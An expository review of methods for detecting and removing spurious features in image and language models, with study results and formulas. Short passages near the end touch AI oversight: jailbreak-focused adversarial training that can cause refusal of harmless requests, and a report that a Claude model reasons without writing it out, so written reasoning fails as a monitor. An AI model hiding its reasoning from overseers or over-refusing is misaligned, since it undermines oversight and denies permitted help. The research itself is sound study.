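4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using no more than $K$ of the parts.

The fitted model $g$ minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where $f(z)$ is the original model's output on copy $z$, $z'$ records which parts the copy still has, and $D(x,z)$ is the copy's distance from the original input $x$. The weights of $g$ are the explanation.

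Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.9 for "wolf" whenever a photograph contains snow, and 0.2 otherwise. LIME correctly gives the snow a weight of 0.7 and the animal a weight of zero. If the classifier instead gives 0.9 when it finds either the animal or the snow, and 0.1 when it finds neither, the best linear fit gives each part a weight of 0.4, assuming that all four copies of the photograph, with each part kept or removed, count equally. Yet removing just the snow from the original photograph would change nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model behaves like this near the input. They also point out that the choice of parts limits what LIME can express. For example, a list of patches can't explain why a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro".

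The simplest heat map is the gradient of the class score, which shows how much a tiny change to each pixel would affect the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that these maps look noisy because the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that people cannot tell apart. Their method averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the image with random noise $g_i$ added:

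$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla S(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and adding more than 50 noisy copies hardly changed the maps. But Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps for comparison, so they judged the results by eye. One criterion was that a map should highlight the object and not the background. This is a poor criterion for finding spurious features, because a faithful map of a network that uses the background would fail it.

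TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), measures how much a model's predictions for a whole class depend on a concept that the user chooses. To test whether stripes matter to "zebra", the user collects a few dozen pictures of striped things and some random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer of the network, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary represents stripes. TCAV then calculates, as Janizek and colleagues' later method does, how the score for "zebra" changes when a picture's activations move slightly in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the "zebra" score rises. Because any set of pictures produces a direction, even if it is meaningless, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different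 random pictures, and keep only concepts whose TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The last method ranks training examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates how a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model. With the sign convention of *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), the influence of training example $i$ on the prediction for a test input $t$ is

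$$\nabla_\theta L_t^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L_i.$$

Here $L_i$ and $L_t$ are the losses on the two examples, with the model's prediction as the label for $t$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive value means that removing the training example would make the model less confident in its prediction. If all the most influential examples for an X-ray carry a hospital's tag, the model may be using the tag.

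### LIME's original faithfulness check

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough to read. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, and restricted them so that no more than ten words affected any prediction. LIME's ten-word explanations included, on average, more than 90% of the words that affected the prediction, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

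These models used individual words, which are also the parts that LIME works with, and one of the models was itself close to linear. The measure penalises LIME for missing important words but not for including unimportant ones. A high score here is weak evidence that LIME would correctly explain an image network whose behaviour may not divide into patches.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran an early test with planted features, adding ten artificial words to the reviews. During training and validation, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, but in the final test it appeared in 10% of both. They then trained pairs of models that had nearly the same validation accuracy but differed by at least 5 points on the final test. A simulated user chose the model whose predictions depended less on the artificial words, according to the explanations. LIME helped this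 user choose the better model more often than a simpler method did. But the simulated user automatically recognised every artificial word as untrustworthy, which real users would have to work out. The researchers' experiments with people are a different kind of evidence.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues removed that assumption in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They used X-rays of children's hands labelled by stage of bone development, X-rays of knees labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten breeds of dog. In each training set, they altered the images of one class by adding a hospital tag, adding vertical stripes, or blurring the background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

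They confirmed that a model relied on the planted feature with a spurious score. For a model $f$, a planted feature $s$ and the class $j$ that it marks, the score is

$$P\big[f(x + s) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big],$$

the chance that adding the feature to an image switches the model's answer to the marked class. They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for all three features and every class.

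For heat maps, they used a standard measure of visual similarity and treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons.

- **Known-signal detection** compares the spurious model's map of an image containing the planted feature with an ideal map that highlights only that feature. Higher is better.
- **Cause for concern** compares the spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the feature. A high value is bad, because it means that the spurious model's maps look normal.
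- **False alarm** compares the two models' maps of an image with the feature. A high value is bad here too, because it means that the normal model seems to use a feature that it ignores.

Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network.

| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
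|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well when the image contained one and the model relied on it. They did not highlight the blur well, even though the experimenters knew exactly where to look.

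The maps also highlighted tags that the model ignored. In a stricter version of the false-alarm test, Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal model's map with the ideal map of the tag. For gradients on the dog photographs, the similarity was 0.76, slightly higher than the 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag. A user who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned little about whether the model used it.

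The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps would not alert a user to an unknown tag. The Guided Backpropagation result fits this conclusion, since its maps of the two models had a similarity of 0.75. But the other three methods scored below 0.4, which is weak similarity by the paper's own rule of thumb, so their maps of the two models did differ. The maps of two normal models trained from different starting points might differ just as much, and the measure does not account for that. A user also usually has one model and no normal version to compare it with, so a difference helps her only if the map looks wrong by itself.

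TCAV gave clearer results. When the experimenters tested the tag or the stripe as a concept, the scores showed that the spurious model depended on it. TCAV also raised fewer false alarms but failed to detect the blur. When the experimenters tested only concepts a radiologist would think of, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of the spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable, so these scores gave no sign that an unlisted concept mattered more.

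Software can propose candidate concepts so that users don't have to guess them. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur. Other automatic methods have done better. The concept method for audio classifiers described at the start identified three of four learned shortcuts, and Janizek and colleagues found the ink on skin lesions by testing thousands of ordinary words.

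When a test image contained the planted feature, influence ranking returned more training images with that feature for spurious models than for normal ones. This held for all three features, including the blur, but a user could detect the feature only by choosing such an image and recognising what the top-ranked examples had in common. A common quality check for these rankings measures how many of the top-ranked examples belong to the same class as the test image. It was misleading here, because spurious models scored higher on it than normal ones.

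### The blinded user study

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge models that classified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. One of two randomly assigned groups received an explicit warning about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training examples or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they would be to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings follow.

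| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, the median rating never fell below the middle of the scale, whichever explanation participants saw.

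The explanations still had some effect. Among people who received no warning, those who saw only predictions gave both models a 4, while those given SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the spurious model a 3 and the normal one a 4. Their trust depended slightly on how trustworthy the model was, as warranted trust should. Influential examples lowered the rating of both models to 3, which looks more like general doubt.

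In both the measurements and the user study, explanations could confirm a suspicion about a visible feature, but they did not reliably reveal a feature that nobody suspected. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a spurious feature to explain images that contain it, and to compute heat maps and TCAV scores for the class it marks. This advice helps with step 2 of the interpretability argument, where a method shows what the model relies on, but step 3 depends on a person noticing a problem that nobody has pointed out.

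All of these models were trained in the standard way. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Harshay Shah and colleagues, who found that gradients can fail to show which features matter in standard networks but did not have this problem in adversarially trained ones. Robust training might therefore have improved the heat maps, but the experiment did not test this.

### Information that people cannot see

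In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply that explanations may contain the necessary information even if people do not notice it. Their method replaces the human user with a classifier.

1. For each planted feature, train 100 models that rely on it and 100 that do not.
2. Use 70 models of each kind to generate explanations, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model it came from.
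3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 models.

The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. This has a basis in information theory. If $P_s$ and $P_n$ are the distributions of explanations from spurious and normal models, the smallest loss that any classifier can reach, in bits, is

$$1 - D_{JS}(P_s, P_n),$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The same score also works for every kind of explanation, which is not true of Adebayo and colleagues' measures.

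Cardozo and colleagues show another weakness in those measures. They made heat maps of pure noise, which contain no information about any model. These maps scored 0.965 on known-signal detection, where perfect maps score 1, and 51% on the new measure.

They tested real explanation methods on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, using a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image as the spurious feature. On flat shapes, the classifier identified the spurious models with 71% to 89% accuracy, depending on the explanation and the planted feature. On three-dimensional scenes, its accuracy was 99% to 100% with heat maps, 68% to 87% with influential training examples and 57% to 72% with concepts.

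Some images had no planted feature and did not belong to the class it marked. A person would see nothing unusual in their heat maps, yet for the three-dimensional scenes the classifier was right at least 98% of the time. Learning a shortcut for one class had apparently changed how the network handled the others.

This shows that Adebayo and colleagues' negative result partly reflects the limits of human inspection. But the title's claim that some explanations "may be effective" for unknown correlations goes beyond what the experiment tested, because the classifier learned from 140 correctly labelled models that all concerned the same planted feature as the test. A hospital with one model and no labelled examples of faulty ones could not train such a classifier. A better test would train the classifier on models with a planted square and check whether it recognised models that rely on a stripe.

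### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Some heat maps mostly reproduce the image, which is one reason they can highlight a tag that the model ignores. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. Second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A method that explains what a network has learned should give very different maps in each comparison.

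Gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which produces a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with GradCAM. The maps from both versions stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model.

After the first few layers were randomized, Integrated Gradients' scores for how much each pixel counted for or against the class no longer correlated with the original scores. But the outline of a bird was still visible in the map. Integrated Gradients multiplies its sensitivities by the image's own pixel values (measured from the baseline), so the image remains visible whatever the network does. A viewer could easily mistake the map for a sensible explanation.

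A tag has sharp edges, so a method that traces edges will highlight it in any model. This may explain why Guided Backpropagation had both the best known-signal score and the worst false-alarm score for the tag in the 2022 study.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a map of a random network and a correct map of a trained one may both show the digit. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while the random network's maps covered both photographs. This was true for both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient.

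Yona and Greenfeld's objection shows that Guided Backpropagation depends at least partly on the model, so failing the original test is not enough to rule it out. The objection also makes the tests less useful for choosing a method, because both methods now pass. But it does not help someone who has an ordinary photograph of one object, because an untrained network's map may look just as convincing as a trained network's. Yona and Greenfeld knew the correct maps only because they had designed the tasks.

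### Testing explanations statistically

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, which made many comparisons without correcting for their number, found brain regions that seemed to respond. According to the paper, heat maps, probes (small models trained to extract some piece of information from a network's activations) and several newer methods produce similar illusions on random networks.

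The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to many randomised versions of the network. If $T$ measures how well the explanation fits the real network, and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ measure the fit for the $B$ randomised ones, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

Twenty randomised networks are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, since $1/21 \approx 0.048$.

The paper applies this to BERT, a language model. Probes could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. Random layers can pass on much of the information already in the words, so a probe can beat chance on a network that has learned nothing, and beating chance is not enough to show that BERT represents sentiment.

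The same mistake is possible with spurious features. A probe might identify the hospital from a pneumonia model's activations because the X-ray contains a metal token. This would not show that the model uses the hospital to predict pneumonia, or even that training made the hospital identifiable from the activations.

Several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. The paper considers this the deeper problem, and comparison with random networks does not solve it. In its example, two internal units each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Switching off everything an explanation leaves out does not change the network's behaviour, whether the explanation is "the first unit does it", "the second unit does it" or "both do it". A researcher can distinguish them by forcing each unit on in turn while the input is off, because only the third explanation predicts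 that the output will turn on both times.

The classifier that accepts either a wolf or snow has the same structure. Removing the snow from a photograph of a wolf doesn't change its answer, so a tester who tries only that might wrongly conclude that it ignores snow. Removing the wolf and keeping the snow would show that snow alone is enough. The team that found the source tags on horse photographs ran both kinds of test, removing the tag from photographs of horses and adding it to one of a car.

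The paper points out that many of the fixes so far, such as comparing probes with random baselines, are themselves statistical, in response to the objection that better methods will fix these problems without a new statistical framework. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to form hypotheses rather than test them. Much of the search for unsuspected spurious features is exploratory, and the statistical tests become relevant once someone has a candidate feature. Even then, passing them shows only that an explanation reflects something the network learned. A faithful map of a network that learned to identify wolves by the snow around them should pass as easily as a map of one that learned to use the wolf itself.

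### Explanations made to mislead

All of these tests assume nobody is trying to hide the flaw. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone can deliberately make both methods give misleading explanations. Other work, cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, altered images so that the heat map changed while the prediction stayed the same.

This matters most when the developer has something to gain from approval, as when a company tries to convince a regulator that its credit model is fair. If the developer can produce a reassuring explanation whatever the model does, the regulator's trust is unwarranted, because it would not change if the model got worse. Planted-feature tests do not protect against this, because a method can pass them on honestly built models and still fail on one designed to produce misleading explanations.

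### From planted flaws to natural ones

Planting a spurious feature lets experimenters count how often explanation methods miss it. Reports of naturally occurring spurious features mostly describe successes, since nobody can report a feature that every inspection missed.

But the planted models are extreme. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as spurious only if it switched its answer more than 85% of the time, and they left out models that switched between 10% and 85% of the time. Many natural models probably fall in this gap because they use a spurious feature along with real signs of disease, as the COVID-19 detectors may have done. A weaker dependence should be harder to see in a heat map. Natural features can also be more spread out than a tag. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of a chest X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital, so a correct heat map might cover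 the whole image and be useless to a radiologist. The blur is the planted feature most like this, and heat maps did worst on it.

In other ways, the planted tests may be too pessimistic. The cause-for-concern measure assumes that the user sees only images without the spurious feature. A developer who inspects her own training data will usually see images that contain it, because the model learned the feature from those images. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, which helps to explain how a heat map could expose the tags when nobody suspected them. An expert may also recognise something odd that the participants in a study of dog breeds would not.

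A method's failure to find a planted feature is therefore more informative than its success. If a method misses a blur that almost completely controls a model's answers, there is little reason to rely on it for subtler features of the same kind. If it finds a printed tag, that supports using it to look for other small, visible marks. But when the same method finds no spurious features, that is little evidence that the model ignores scanner settings, image processing or anything else that leaves no mark a person would recognise.

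## Finding and removing spurious features in language models

A model keeps using a spurious feature after someone finds it, so the model's users have to either repair the model or stop relying on it. Researchers have tested repairs on language models and on classifiers built from them. Some repairs edit the model's internal features, while others change the training data or the final classifier.

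### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Each number is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of features from a much larger set, with only a few active at a time.

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one point in the network.
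2. Train the autoencoder to rebuild each recorded list from a set of fixed directions. The training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total weight on the directions, which pushes most weights to zero.
3. Read the passages where a direction has the most weight, and label it accordingly, for example "female pronouns".
4. To remove that feature, set its weight to zero and let the language model continue from the altered activations.

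Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x),$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its weight, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. They used 64 times as many directions as there are numbers in $x$. The unexplained part accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. Crowdworkers rated the features as much easier to interpret than single neurons.

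An autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations well without finding the features the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to repair a classifier that labels people as professors or nurses based on short professional biographies. Every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier that detected only gender would have scored perfectly on that data. They tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

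The classifier was a linear model on top of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Their method, SHIFT, begins by estimating how much each feature contributes to the classifier's performance:

$$\text{effect of feature } i = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x),$$

where $m$ is the loss on biography $x$. Calculating this exactly for every feature would be slow, so they approximated it with a version of Integrated Gradients. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is less of a concern here, because the question is what happens when a feature goes all the way to its baseline of zero.

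This produced a list of 67 features. The researchers read the passages that most activated each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the person's profession, and set those 55 to zero. The classifier can then optionally be trained further on the original, flawed data.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
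| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Ideal: trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

An output unrelated to gender would match gender 50% of the time. After SHIFT, the classifier's output came close to this, and with further training the classifier was as accurate overall as the ideal classifier. The further training helped even though gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training data, apparently because the classifier could no longer use most of the gender features.

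Choosing features by human judgement also worked at least as well as choosing them automatically using labelled, balanced data. However, the judges had built the gender correlation into the training set themselves, so the experiment did not test Marks and colleagues' claim that nobody needs to know the unintended signal in advance.

*FIND* (2020) shows that removing features based on human judgement can make a model more biased. Crowdworkers looked at word clouds representing the features of text classifiers. The researchers disabled a feature when most workers did not match it to the class it supported. On two collections of abusive comments, this increased the classifiers' gender bias. The word clouds may have misrepresented what some features did, and many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about a gender. When one annotator instead disabled every feature involving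 gendered words, 18 out of 30 on average, bias fell on nearly every measure.

### Whether deleting words would have been enough

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the professor and nurse task is too easy to show that sparse autoencoders are useful. Marks and colleagues removed 55 features, 10 of which came from the very start of the network, where the activations represent little more than individual words. Removing only those 10 gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

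An even simpler repair, which needs no autoencoder, is to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and train a new classifier. This gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with further training. The new classifier used an earlier layer of the network than Marks and colleagues did. With their layer, accuracy was 86.5%.

Word deletion requires someone to know already that gender is the problem, while a list of influential features could reveal it. But SHIFT may have succeeded here only because removing the features had the same effect as deleting the words. If so, it could fail wherever word deletion fails. Removing only the 45 later features still raised accuracy well above the original 61.9%, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

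The critique recommends harder tests, such as separating correctness from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in models that score responses. It mentions promising follow-up work on more complex datasets, though still in fairly artificial settings. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the biographies as a benchmark, comparing its own method with SHIFT on three language models.

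### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help a classifier work on unfamiliar data. The classifier had to detect from a language model's activations whether a user's request was harmful. The researchers compared an ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations, with sparse probes, which use only a few autoencoder features. They expected the sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar data because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less able to learn minor spurious correlations.

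The training set had 4,046 requests. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply. Some other requests contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as counting its words. The unfamiliar set had 3,850 requests from different sources, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks.

The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on ordinary test data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. A probe using the single best autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, a sparse probe did well on ordinary test data but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

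Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals, its performance fell by 0.002 on ordinary test data and by 0.048 on the unfamiliar set. Smith and colleagues also suggest that spurious patterns may have clear features in the autoencoder, so choosing a few features would not favour the real signal over them.

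Sparse autoencoders helped the team find spurious cues in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which worked only because the harmful requests contained no questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data. Without that change, the probe might have learned the same cues.

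Finding spurious features may not require a sparse autoencoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could also identify spurious correlations. For example, a researcher can train a linear probe and read the texts that activate it most. Sparse autoencoders sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers report that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough alternative.

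Smith and colleagues still consider sparse autoencoders useful for exploring unexplained failures, but they made basic research on them a lower priority. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the DeepMind team's wider move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working directly on practical safety problems.

### Proposing cues and checking them with rewritten texts

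*UNMASK* looks for spurious features in the text instead of the activations. Its procedure has four stages.

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that predict a label, and a second test on separate data checks that the correlation holds there too.
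3. For each remaining pattern, a language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and another model checks the rewriting. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls reliably, the classifier was using the pattern.
4. The programs sort the training data into groups with and without each pattern, and standard methods use these groups to retrain the classifier.

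The main test used MultiNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure selected ten patterns, including negation and word overlap between the two sentences. BERT relied on nine, while RoBERTa, a similar model with better pretraining, relied on six. One pattern raised the odds of a label tenfold in the data, but neither model used it, so the third stage provides information that the dataset's statistics do not.

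On film reviews, the procedure found strongly predictive words but no reliance on them. This is right in one sense, because approving words are core features of a positive review. However, the rewriting has to keep the review positive, so it may replace one approving word with another. The result therefore shows that the classifier does not depend on particular approving words, but not that it ignores approving words in general.

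Retraining improved performance on texts where the patterns mislead. The best method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set that separates word overlap from meaning. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained about 4 points.

A second experiment used online comments labelled as toxic or not, where a mention of a group such as a religion can be a spurious sign of toxicity. Retraining BERT's last layer on the automatically found groups raised accuracy in the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% in the worst group using human-labelled groups. The procedure recovered six of the eight identities in the human labels without using those labels.

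Last-layer retraining was the best retraining method for the comments but did not help on MultiNLI. The procedure only works on patterns that a short program can detect, which excludes topic and writing style. Rewriting a text can accidentally change its other properties, although 94 of 100 checked rewrites kept the right answer. Because the procedure often removes several patterns at once, it may overestimate the effect of each.

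### Whitening the activations

Developers often build a classifier by fitting a linear probe to a pretrained network's activations. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that standard training favours directions in which the activations vary a lot. The usual penalty on the size of the weights is equivalent to

$$\tau\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

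where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$, $v_j$ is that direction's influence on the output for a typical change, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the variance is 25 along a background direction and 1 along a bird direction, the same influence costs 25 times less through the background.

Whitening removes this difference. The developer centres the activations, rotates them into uncorrelated directions and rescales each direction to have the same variance, then fits the probe as usual. The developer doesn't need to name the spurious feature or label any groups.

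On the Waterbirds photographs, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points, and it also helped on photographs of faces. On MultiNLI, the only text dataset in the main comparison, it made no significant difference. The probe came to rely on lower-variance directions there, but these were apparently no better. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation, the spurious feature in this test, may not be the kind of simple, high-variance feature that whitening suppresses. The method assumes that high-variance features are more likely to be spurious, which is not guaranteed for language.

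### Training on ties

Developers also tune language models on people's choices between pairs of responses, and these choices can contain spurious correlations. When UNMASK's first two stages ran on RewardBench2, a collection of such choices, length and formatting often predicted which response was preferred. In the mathematics questions, a teacher-like opening predicted the preference.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studies direct preference optimisation, a common tuning method. The method minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number to a probability and the margin $m$ measures how much more the model favours the preferred response than it did before tuning. Any feature that predicts people's choices can increase the margin. Moya and colleagues cite their earlier finding that more data of the same kind does not remove the model's reliance on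 such features.

A tie is a pair of responses of equal quality that differ only in spurious features. During training, each response is equally likely to be labelled the better one, so the average loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big].$$

This is smallest when $m = 0$, so training pushes the model to treat the two responses alike. A tie has no effect if the model already does so. Moya and colleagues therefore tune the model once without ties, select the ties where its margins are largest in either direction, and tune again from the start with those ties included. For a simple linear model whose ties vary randomly in a particular way, they prove that selecting ties this way is best on average for small adjustments, among methods that use only the margins.

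They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model. In one task, the model chose between two hotels. The better choice depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, while seven other details, such as the building's age, only correlated with it. In the other task, people always preferred the safer of two responses, which usually had more emojis. The test data reversed the spurious correlations.

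| Task | 500 ties chosen at random | 500 ties chosen by margin |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

In the hotel experiment, training on 300 selected ties worked better than training on 750 random ones. But the experimenters could create exact ties because they knew which details were spurious and could change them without affecting quality. Shortening an answer without making it less useful is much harder than removing an emoji. Like group DRO, tie training fixes a problem that someone has already identified.

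### Adversarial training of language models

In adversarial training for language models, developers search for prompts, or small changes to a model's internal activations, that make the model comply with harmful requests, then train it to refuse in those cases. This can make the same attacks and similar ones less likely to succeed, but it requires extra computation and can make the model refuse harmless requests that look harmful.

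A model could resist all the attacks in its training by refusing any request with alarming words or the typical wording of a jailbreak. It would score high on robustness while relying on spurious signs of harm. A fair test therefore needs harmful requests that look innocent and harmless ones that look dangerous. Smith and colleagues included both in their data, and their linear probe succeeded on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which suggests that the model's activations contained a more general sign of harm. But they had not chosen those jailbreaks to fool the probe, so the result does not measure adversarial robustness. It also does not show that this information affected whether the model refused.

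Another reason for caution is that training a linear probe to resist small changes to its activations could increase its reliance on a high-variance spurious feature. Adversarial training with a small $\ell_2$ budget shifts the probe's weight towards high-variance features, as in Ilyas and colleagues' two-class example. Whitening does the opposite, and on Waterbirds this improved worst-group accuracy.

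Training a model to behave well may also fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often changed their behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers also cannot rely on a model's written reasoning to show what it uses to reach an answer, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In response, the team has shifted effort from its long-term aim of fully explaining how the networks work to monitoring internal activations and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

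## Experiments on whether explanations help people trust the right models

Researchers have tested whether people recognise a spurious feature when an explanation shows it, and whether they then trust the model less. The participants ranged from crowdworkers to professional data scientists.

### Spotting a bad classifier

In the best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light area at the bottom.

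"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes an experiment with a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken a graduate machine learning course, saw ten of its predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted it to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME's explanations of the ten predictions and answered the same questions. Before the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the cue.

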